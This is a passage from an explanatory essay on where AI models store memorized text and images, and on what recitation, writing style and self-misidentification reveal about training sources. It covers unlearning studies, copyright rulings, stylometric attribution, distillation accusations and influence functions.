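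Huang and colleagues conclude that the model may memorize only some of the tokens and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction. The swaps alone don't establish this. A model that has recited "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four" may need a memory of *Harry Potter* to continue with "Privet Drive", but the words it has just recited, rather than the opening ones, could trigger that memory. The researchers also replaced one activation at a time, and another activation can sometimes make up for a missing one, just as the watermark made up for a misleading background in the additive classifier.

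A control model that Huang and colleagues trained from the same starting point, but without the inserted passages, provides better evidence. It correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens taken from 120 recited passages, so roughly that share of the recitation required no exposure to the passages. Some of the passages were shuffled into nonsense, so the share is presumably higher for ordinary prose.

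### Lending a memory to another model

The other three-quarters of the tokens did depend on something the model had learned from the passages. To locate it, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model that had memorized a passage into the control while both processed the same opening. Copying the final layer's activations made the control produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' activations were largely interchangeable. But whichever activations they copied, the control could produce only one or two memorized tokens, and by the fourth the success rate was almost zero.

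Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's activation separately. The researchers tested whether the control's own versions of these components could do the work. They compared copying a component's output with copying only its input, so that the control had to compute the output with its own weights:

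share done by the control's weights = (success with copied input − baseline) / (success with copied output − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate when they copied neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is 10%, and that success rises to 50% with the copied output and 34% with the copied input. The share is then the input's 24-point gain divided by the output's 40-point gain, or 60%.

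In most layers the share was above 50%, even though the control had never been trained on the passages. In a few of the lower layers it was only about 30%, and Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store some of the memorized information. Their results suggest that the model rebuilds a passage mostly with general mechanisms, but also uses information specific to the passage, which is more concentrated in some layers than others.

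### Unlearning a paragraph through 0.1% of the weights

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, make a stronger case that memorized text has a location inside the model. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on the Pile. When given the first half of 13,450 paragraphs, each 100 tokens long, the model recited the second half exactly for 442 of them.

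The researchers then computed gradients to find the weights that mattered most to each recitation. A gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would affect a chosen objective, which here was to make the memorized paragraph less likely while leaving the model's continuations of other paragraphs unchanged. They then adjusted only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, about 125,000, for ten steps. This disrupted the recitation at least as well as adjusting every weight, and did less damage to the other paragraphs. Adjusting a random 0.1% of weights did not work.

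An attention head in a low layer stood out. It concentrates on rare words, and across the prompts, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention the head gave it was −0.97. The recitations also depended heavily on rare words. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

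However, disrupting a recitation is easier than removing a text, because a change can stop the recitation without affecting the part of the model that stores the text. Huang and colleagues tested whether the paragraphs were gone by shifting where the prompts began or ended, or by replacing words with similar ones. After sparse fine-tuning, which adjusts 0.1% of the weights, the original prompts recovered 23 tokens on average, and the best of the varied prompts recovered 34 to 36. For this method and a related one that adjusts all the weights, the share of paragraphs the model could still recite in full rose from 22% to 56% with the varied prompts.

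The comparison somewhat favors the varied prompts, because the researchers tried about 1,000 of them for each paragraph and took the best result. But no number of prompts should recover 50 exact tokens of an unpredictable paragraph that the model no longer encodes. The adjustments had evidently stopped certain prompts from retrieving many of the paragraphs without removing those paragraphs from the model.

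### Four neurons for a photograph?

Researchers have had the same argument about images. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy its training pictures. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number from its inputs. They searched in the value layers of the model's cross-attention, where information from the caption enters the picture, using captions known to trigger copying:

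1. Find the neurons that respond to a caption much more strongly than they do to ordinary captions.
2. Switch them off, adding more neurons until different starting noise no longer leads toward the same picture.
3. Switch them back on one at a time, and keep only those that the copying needs.

For pictures the model copied exactly, the median number of neurons chosen was four, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the chosen neurons reduced the typical similarity to the original picture from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80.

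A few neurons can't contain a detailed photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. Some of the neurons weren't specific to one picture. One was involved in copying many pictures of people and another in copying many podcast covers, and these two accounted for 17% of the exactly copied pictures.

In *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers and a new colleague then tested whether the pictures were gone. They started from the model's embedding of each caption, the numbers it converts the words into, and adjusted these in 50 small steps to make the altered model produce the original picture. They also tested Wanda, a method that removes the weights with the strongest effect on the model's activity. They counted a picture as copied if at least one of ten attempts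 came close enough to it.

| Model and pictures | Copied from the caption | Copied from the adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo, memorized pictures | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda, memorized pictures | 0% | 72% |
| Pictures the model had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is essential because an embedding contains enough numbers to encode a description of the picture. With more than 500 steps, the method can reproduce an arbitrary picture that the model never memorized. It almost never did so with 50 steps (another test found a rate of 2%), so the copies are good evidence that the pictures were still in the weights. For many of these pictures, a single step was enough to get around NeMo.

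### Many triggers or many places?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization in these models isn't local. For one memorized picture, they started the search from 100 random embeddings. All 100 led to the picture, though the final embeddings were scattered at least as widely as the random ones. The model's activations also differed about as much between these embeddings as between the captions of different pictures. NeMo and Wanda often selected different weights for different embeddings. With Wanda, the selections for two embeddings usually shared less than 60% of their combined weights.

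This is strong evidence against a single trigger, but weaker evidence about where the picture is stored. Many different embeddings could still lead to the same location in the model. The value layers compute their activations directly from the embedding, so scattered embeddings would produce scattered activations there however the model stored the picture. The researchers found similar variation in the other layers, which is stronger evidence, but they measured it at the first step of generation, before much of the picture had formed.

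The attempts at removal also suggest that a picture's encoding is widely spread. Removing 10% of the weights in the layers that Wanda targets, instead of 1%, got rid of the memorized pictures but badly damaged the model's other output. Retraining all of the weights was successful. This training used many adjusted embeddings, each paired with a picture that resembled the original without copying it. Afterward, the search recovered only 2% of the pictures, and the quality of the model's ordinary output did not suffer. Retraining only a small set of added weights failed.

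### Flat directions

Memorized texts may share a kind of structure even if no text has its own small set of weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a structure in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.

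Suppose one direction matters moderately to each of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for every text. Another matters only to a single memorized passage, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second. Directions that matter only to particular passages should therefore look almost flat when averaged over many texts, so someone can find them without knowing which passages the model has memorized.

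Measuring every curvature in a large model is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation. For a block of weights that turns inputs into outputs, each direction pairs an input pattern i with an output pattern j:

average curvature(i, j) ≈ strength of input pattern i × sensitivity of the error to output pattern j

They sorted the pairs by this product, kept the highest until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo 2 7B and measured how much of its original performance the model retained:

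| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recitation of famous historical quotations fell to 16.1%. An earlier method that learns to suppress specific passages did nearly as well on the training passages, at 6.0%, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The flat directions therefore seem to support recitation in general, including recitation of texts the researchers hadn't targeted.

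But the model also uses these directions for other tasks. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or that precise calculation may need its own narrow, specialized directions. Factual recall also suffered, especially for rarer facts, and accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The researchers can separate the structure that recitation depends on from logical reasoning, but not from arithmetic or factual recall.

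### Watching Pythia memorize

The studies so far examined finished models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how memorization develops during training, using saved versions of Pythia models. They split each change in a model's error on a passage into contributions from individual training examples and from weight decay, a standard procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. Each contribution is a product:

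change in error = −(sensitivity of the passage × size of the update × alignment)

Alignment ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when an update moves the weights in a direction that helps the model predict the passage, and negative when the update moves them the other way.

The researchers compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data, memorized passages that occur at most five times, and passages of both kinds that the model had not memorized. For most of training, the alignment between a passage and an update from that same passage was 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for the rare memorized ones, and about 0.18 for the unmemorized ones. The model therefore learns unusually efficiently from a memorized passage each time the passage appears.

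The frequent passages needed so much repetition because updates from other texts tended to undo what the model had learned about them. This effect was close to zero for the rare passages, which may be why the model retained them from so few copies. The model learned and forgot the passages mostly in its lower layers, the same region that Stoehr's and Huang's groups had pointed to.

Eichin and colleagues then set the most influential weights to zero. In the model with a billion weights, zeroing at most 0.002% of them, or about 20,000, stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages, with little effect on how well it predicted the unmemorized ones. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

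This result is weaker evidence for localization than it looks, because the same head served all of the passages and so can't be where each one is stored. It is more likely part of a shared mechanism for looking up or continuing memorized text. The researchers also chose the weights using the same 64 memorized passages they tested on, and they counted a passage as gone if its original prompt no longer produced it. They say it remains unclear how these deletions affect robustness. Both GPT-Neo and Stable Diffusion had passed a similar test before varied prompts or adjusted embeddings brought the memorized material back.

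The experiments suggest that recitation often relies on a few shared components that recognize a cue, while the information needed to produce the text or picture is spread more widely and overlaps with what the model uses for other tasks. This would explain why a recitation is easy to interrupt even though the memorized material is hard to remove. This explanation remains a hypothesis for the largest models, since the biggest language model in these studies had about seven billion weights.

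### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two models that produce identical output but work in completely different ways. The example starts with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. A small neural network draws each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center and returning the pixel's color.

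The researchers gave a second network the same design but random starting weights, and trained it with conventional gradient descent to match the first network's color at every pixel. It learned to draw what looks like exactly the same skull.

Because each network has only a few inputs, one can map how every neuron responds across the whole picture. In the Picbreeder network, the maps are symmetric from an early layer on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the maps are irregular patchworks, and the left-right symmetry appears only in the final layer.

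Changing individual weights shows the same difference. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight the researchers varied distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately when one rule could cover both, and entangled because features that should be independent change together.

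These results may not carry over to language models, because they come from tiny networks that each draw a single picture, which Kumar and colleagues call a toy domain. Training a network on one skull doesn't push it to learn what skulls have in common, while a language model trains on a vast range of texts and might do better by learning one rule for all of them. The Picbreeder network also had an unusual history, in that people had selected its ancestors over many generations and symmetry appeared long before the skull did.

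The objection has some force against the broader hypothesis that large models also have fractured representations, because the evidence for it is mostly indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different methods for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but the researchers point out that it could have learned either a single method or just more special cases. We can't tell which from its correct answers, just as we can't tell from a perfect skull how the network drew it.

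The objection does not undermine the narrower conclusion that identical output does not imply identical internals, because one counterexample is enough to establish that. Two language models could recite the same page word for word, one partly through a mechanism it uses for thousands of texts and the other through structure that serves only that page, and a transcript would not show which was which.

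### Do the weights contain a copy?

Courts have had to rule on a version of this question before researchers agreed on an answer. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich noted that simple prompts had produced the lyrics and inferred that they were fixed in the model's weights, but left open how. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion's weights stored no copies of Getty's pictures.

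| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's language models | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs from Getty's catalog |
| Main evidence about the weights | Lyrics produced from simple prompts | Explanations of how the model learns and works |
| Legal question | Did the weights reproduce the lyrics? | Was the model an "infringing copy"? |
| Finding | The weights contained the lyrics | The weights stored no copies |

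The findings are compatible because they concern different works in different models. GEMA chose songs that the model could recite. Getty argued that an infringing copy need not store the work, so it did not have to show that anyone could recover a particular photograph from the weights, and its watermarked images couldn't have shown that.

The laws also differ. European copyright law covers reproduction by any means and in any form, which makes it easier to treat a set of weights as a reproduction even if nobody can say which weights hold the words. The UK provision in the London case applies to an article that is an infringing copy, which the judge interpreted to mean that the article must store the work.

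The Munich court's inference is reasonable for long, distinctive lyrics and does not depend on the localization debate. Even if a model predicts a quarter of the words from general knowledge of the language, the rest must come from something it learned about the song. Whether that information counts as a copy is a legal question, and finding the neurons involved would not answer it.

The High Court's finding is right about most pictures, but it would be wrong as a general statement about Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, as saying in 2022 that the company had squeezed two billion images, or 100 terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all. But some pictures can take up much more space than the average. The originals averaged about 50 kilobytes, so the 109 that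 Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered would take up about 5.5 megabytes, less than 0.3% of the file. The model therefore has room to encode a few pictures in detail while storing almost nothing specific about the others.

Either ruling could still change. The Munich decision came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal. Getty is disputing the legal test in its appeal, so it could win even if the High Court's finding that the weights stored no copies stands.

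Under copyright law, if a model contains a copy of a work, creating the model or downloading it to another computer makes a new copy, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the work. If it doesn't, only the output can infringe. The US Copyright Office has said that anything model weights contain is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no cases for this. They think that under current law, American courts will most likely settle on a functional test, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They don't think this would be good policy.

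Such a test would let courts ignore where the text is, but the outcome would depend heavily on the extraction method. After NeMo, the original captions recover only a fifth of the memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion, while an adjusted embedding recovers nearly all of them. Finding that embedding requires access to the weights and a copy of the target picture, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward.

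## What do style and verbal habits reveal about where a model learned them?

When a chatbot writes like a competitor's model, or introduces itself by the competitor's name, people often conclude that its developer trained it on the competitor's output. Developers call this kind of training distillation, and they call the model that supplies the output the teacher and the model trained on it the student. But a verbal habit is harder to trace than a recited page, which anyone can check against the original. Many different texts could have taught a model to open every answer with "Certainly!"

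Researchers in stylometry have long made similar inferences about human authors, using statistics of writing style to work out who wrote a text. The field's best-known success depended on conditions that rarely hold for language models.

### Who wrote the Federalist Papers?

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under the name "Publius" to win support for the US Constitution. According to *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, scholars generally credit 51 to Hamilton, 14 to Madison, 5 to Jay and 3 to Hamilton and Madison together. Either Hamilton or Madison could have written the other 12. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a famous study of these 12 in 1964.

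The features readers notice first did little to distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's. The two wrote sentences of similar length, and the use of words like "war" and "executive" depends on an essay's subject, as Mosteller explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Mosteller Joins Federalist Query*. He and Wallace relied mainly on function words such as "upon", "of" and "an", which writers use at fairly steady rates whatever the subject.

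Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison, according to Time's *Madison's Avenue*. In a paper of 2,000 words, we would therefore expect six uses from Hamilton and a third of a use from Madison. If the word turns up at random at each writer's usual rate, the probability of seeing it k times when we expect m is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

| Uses of "upon" | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
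|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 71.7% | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 1.5% | 23.9% | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | About even |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.44% | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

If the two men were equally likely to be the author before counting, these ratios are also the odds afterward. Other words add evidence, and if their counts are independent, one can multiply the ratios. Writers tend to use a word in clusters, which makes the true ratios less extreme, and Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this. They concluded that Madison wrote eleven of the papers and put the odds that he also wrote the twelfth at 80 to 1.

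These odds only compare Madison with Hamilton. The absence of "upon" from a paper doesn't favor Madison over anyone else who avoids the word. Mosteller and Wallace could ignore other writers because historians had already narrowed the candidates to these two.

### How attributions go wrong

In 1989 the literary scholar Donald Foster argued that Shakespeare might have written "A Funeral Elegy", a 1612 poem signed "W. S." He later supported this with Shaxicon, his database of Shakespeare's rarer words. *Smoking Guns and Silver Bullets* (Elliott and Valenza, 2001) reports that the evidence persuaded many American scholars but that British scholars disagreed sharply. In a letter printed in *Attributing A Funeral Elegy*, Kent Hieatt called Shaxicon a valuable introductory tool but warned that its matches needed support from other evidence, including the context of each pair of words.

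In 2002 Foster conceded that the poem looked like the work of the playwright John Ford, after reading an article by the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat. His essay about the mistake, *An elegy to the error* in Times Higher Education, explains that he had considered every known writer with the initials W. S. and every published writer of memorial verse from 1570 to 1630. He had noticed that Ford's writing resembled the elegy, but he took Ford for an imitator of W. S., partly because he didn't think Ford would deceive the dead man's family, whom Ford knew well.

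A rare phrase that the elegy shares with Shakespeare is weak evidence that he, rather than Ford, wrote it if Ford, who knew Shakespeare's work and borrowed from it, was about as likely to use the phrase. The likelihood ratio between the two poets would then be close to 1, even if most people would never write the phrase. Striking phrases are especially risky evidence because other writers notice and copy them.

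A classifier meant to identify authors by their style can rely on their topics instead. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori and Cheung, 2021) tests for this by swapping authors' topics between training and testing. Suppose Ann and Ben write about politics in the training texts, while Carl and Dora write about sports. In the test, Ann and Ben write about sports, and Carl and Dora write about politics. If the classifier attributes Ann's sports article to Carl, it has probably followed the topic. If it picks Ben, it has failed to distinguish Ann's style from his.

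Features based on parts of speech, such as nouns and prepositions, were the least sensitive to topic. The pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa did poorly, worse even than simple counts of word sequences. A more powerful classifier can be worse at this task because it can also learn more about the topics.

Most attribution methods assume that authors aren't trying to hide their identity. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked people with no background in stylometry to disguise their writing, and to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The disguises reduced the accuracy of the tested methods to the level of guessing. The imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the method.

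### Telling language models apart

Language models have recognizable styles too. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

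Because every model answered the same prompts, the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognizing the topics of the prompts. To find out what it was using, the researchers removed different kinds of information from the responses and trained it again:

| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
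| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word frequencies alone accounted for most of the classifier's accuracy, as they did in attributing the Federalist Papers. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other chatbots. More conspicuously, ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". But the classifier also did well on translations, which contain none of the original words, so the models must also differ in what they say and how they organize it.

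The differences are smaller between closely related models. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Does a shared style mean shared training?

A model trained on another model's responses picks up its style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Meta's Llama and another on responses from Google's Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. We would therefore expect a strong resemblance if a developer had trained heavily on another model's output. To infer such training from a resemblance, we also need to know how often models resemble each other for other reasons.

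Two models can write alike because they learned from the same teacher. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who compared only these two models might wrongly conclude that one had learned from the other.

The true source may also be missing from the candidates, as Ford was. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chatbots, then left out one model at a time and trained the classifier on the rest. When they left out Grok, the classifier labeled 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT's. The classifier had to choose one of the five remaining models, and ChatGPT's style was the closest, so this result doesn't mean that Grok learned from ChatGPT.

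A resemblance between two models doesn't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was the model left out, the classifier labeled 55.9% of its responses as Phi-4's. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before Microsoft released Phi-4, so GPT-4o can hardly have got its style from Phi-4. Influence in the other direction is more plausible because Phi-4 was trained on a large amount of model-generated text.

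Other researchers have tried to identify a student's teacher directly. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity of the two models' outputs nor perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, was reliable. Recurring sequences of parts of speech worked better. Their accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing but, according to the paper, leaves considerable room for improvement.

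Comparing a student's similarity to each candidate teacher before and after distillation can help identify which one it learned from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's similarity to teacher A rose from 0.79 to 0.80, while its similarity to teacher B rose from 0.30 to 0.60. The larger increase points to B, even though the student is still more similar to A.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-distillation base model as a reference in this way. Its controlled tests started with 24 students, made from four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 that distillation had improved. It also cut the teachers' responses to the same maximum length, because length alone might otherwise have revealed the teacher.

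Outsiders often can't get the base model behind a commercial chatbot, so *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only the current outputs of the student and the candidate teachers. It picked the documented teacher for every student it evaluated. This is good evidence that a teacher's style can survive later training, but the method only chooses among a pool of candidates. In an actual dispute, the teacher might not be in the pool, or the model might not have had a teacher.

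A model might also have several teachers, so that the question of which model taught it has no single right answer. X-Coder, one of the real models in the reference-based study, trained on code from multiple reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, and the prompts came from OpenAI's o3-mini.

### When a model gives another model's name

Models often give another model's name, so a model that calls itself Claude may not be much clearer evidence of where it learned its habits than one that overuses "based on". *Who do LLMs self-identify as* describes a test of 190 models with eight short questions in eight languages, each asked five times. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

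With 320 answers per model, an error rate of only 0.5% gives each model an 80% chance of using a wrong name at least once, if the errors are independent. A single screenshot of a chatbot using the wrong name is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual about its training.

Frequent errors are more informative, especially if they favor one name. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. The chat versions of OLMo named ChatGPT with similar consistency. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names 88% of the time but spread them over more than a dozen identities. It seems to lack a stable name of its own rather than to have learned a particular competitor's.

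Training on a competitor's output is one explanation for a consistent wrong name, but there are at least three others:

- Web text: After ChatGPT's release, the web filled up with its answers and with discussion of it. A model could learn from these pages that an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT.
- The prompt: Hidden instructions can supply a name, and the language or wording of a question can suggest one. For *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the survey of 102 models, the researcher excluded 25 further models because every available provider added hidden instructions.
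- Rerouting: The company may have passed the question to another model, which then gave its own name correctly.

Claude models have also misidentified themselves. Asked in Chinese, one said it was Qwen, from Alibaba. Another answer, in Russian, named DeepSeek-V3. A plausible explanation is that Chinese web text about AI assistants is more likely to be about Chinese ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, which fits this explanation.

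The web explanation and the distillation explanation overlap, because many web pages contain chatbot transcripts. A model that learned the name "Claude" from such pages trained on Claude's output, but its developer may not have collected that output deliberately. "The training data contained Claude's output" is a weaker claim than "Moonshot queried Claude to train Kimi".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and displayed the answers as Kimi's. The report also accuses DeepSeek of rerouting some requests from users of coding tools to Claude. A classifier would find Claude's style in such answers, but this would reveal nothing about how Kimi or DeepSeek's models were trained.

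### Which tests could separate the explanations?

Some of these explanations are easy to test, at least for models with public weights. Running the weights on one's own computer rules out rerouting and hidden instructions. Asking a model its name in several languages shows whether the answer depends on the language. The survey of 190 models also included the question "Are you X?" with real names and invented ones, such as "Solace", because a model that answers yes to "Are you Claude?" may answer yes to any such question.

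It is harder to tell whether a model learned to call itself ChatGPT from web text or from deliberate distillation. If the base model uses the name before assistant training, that training isn't needed to explain it. Even then, the developer could have added ChatGPT's output to the earlier training data. OLMo is a better subject because its training data is public. Researchers could remove the conversations in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT and train a control model on the rest. If the control model used its own name or none, those conversations would explain the mistake.

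In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, then compared how often models used different parts of speech. The confused models' outputs differed substantially from those of other models, and the researchers concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, a model's tendency to generate false statements, rather than copying.

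Their comparison is good evidence that these models weren't other companies' models under new names. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model that starts from a different base model and also trains on other data can differ a great deal from its teacher. Calling a wrong name a "hallucination" doesn't explain why a model would give that particular name.

A correct name isn't strong evidence against distillation, either, because a developer can train a model to give the right name without removing anything else it learned from a competitor. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once seemed to name OpenAI as its developer and gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek blamed widely used training data. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity correctly, with the same stock reply.

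### How developers have supported accusations of distillation

The most detailed public accusations of distillation rely on evidence about accounts, not style. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the accounts to the three companies using IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

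The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent coordinated requests, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Information in the requests it attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff there. The activity it attributed to MiniMax fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

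Unlike a shared style, account records can identify who requested the output. The requests also provide evidence of their purpose. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful for training another model. In September, Anthropic described a larger campaign by Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It said Alibaba had added a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning, and had used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

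Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's account of its own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also used the February announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a September 8 advisory.

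After the accusation against Alibaba became public in June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Anthropic was trying to hold back China's technology and that distillation is common across the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both objections could be right even if Alibaba did everything Anthropic described. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

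The account evidence raises the prior odds that Kimi learned from Claude, which makes Kimi's use of Claude's name more convincing as a sign that it did. But neither shows how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

Suspicious accounts and stylistic resemblance can each reveal cases that the other might miss. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that only did this would have no suspicious accounts, but its model might still pick up Claude's style. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used Claude to score and filter training data, according to the same report. That filtering could improve a model without making it sound like Claude.

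## Do the training examples that resemble an output cause it?

Outsiders often have to guess a model's sources from its output, but a developer can search the training data. Suppose a chatbot says that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and a search turns up a web page that says so. The chatbot may have learned the fact from that page, learned it from a different page, or inferred it from one that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) raise this last possibility in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

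A supporting text states or resembles a model's output, whether or not it caused that output. An influential example is a training example whose presence in the training data changes the output. A text can be both, but experiments have found that the texts that best support an answer are often not the ones that affect it most.

### Shared words and gradients

One can look for supporting texts without using the model at all. BM25, a standard search method, ignores word order and ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. In simplified form,

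score = sum, over the shared words, of log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word)

In a collection of a million texts, a shared word that occurs in 100 of them adds 9.2 to the score, while one that occurs in 100,000 adds 2.3. The full formula also accounts for repeated words and the length of each text.

BM25 gives the same ranking whichever model produced the output, even if that model never trained on any of the texts. A high rank alone therefore can't show that a text influenced a particular model.

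Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an output would change if a training example counted slightly more in training. Retraining a large model for every example would be hopelessly expensive, so the method works from the trained model:

influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

- g(example) is the gradient of the loss, or error, on the training example. It indicates which changes to the weights would help the model predict the example.
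- H is the matrix of the loss's curvature, averaged over the training data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the data.
- g(output) is the gradient of the loss on the output, which indicates which changes to the weights would make the output more likely.

The influence is positive if training on the example would make the output more likely, and negative if it would make it less likely.

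Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the output is (1, 1). Text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has (0, 2). Ignoring curvature, both score 2. But if the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, A scores 2/10 = 0.2 while B still scores 2. Training on A has less effect because changing the first weight increases the loss on the rest of the data more sharply.

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the resulting estimates of influence were usually poor in the settings it tested. Changing the training data and observing the result gives more convincing evidence.

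### Removing the texts that state a fact

Akyürek and colleagues created a benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact:

1. Take sentences from Wikipedia that come with a list of the facts each one expresses.
2. Blank out names in the sentences, and train an existing language model further, or fine-tune it, to fill them in.
3. Find the facts that the model gets right only after this fine-tuning.
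4. For each of these facts, check how highly an attribution method ranks the sentences that express it.

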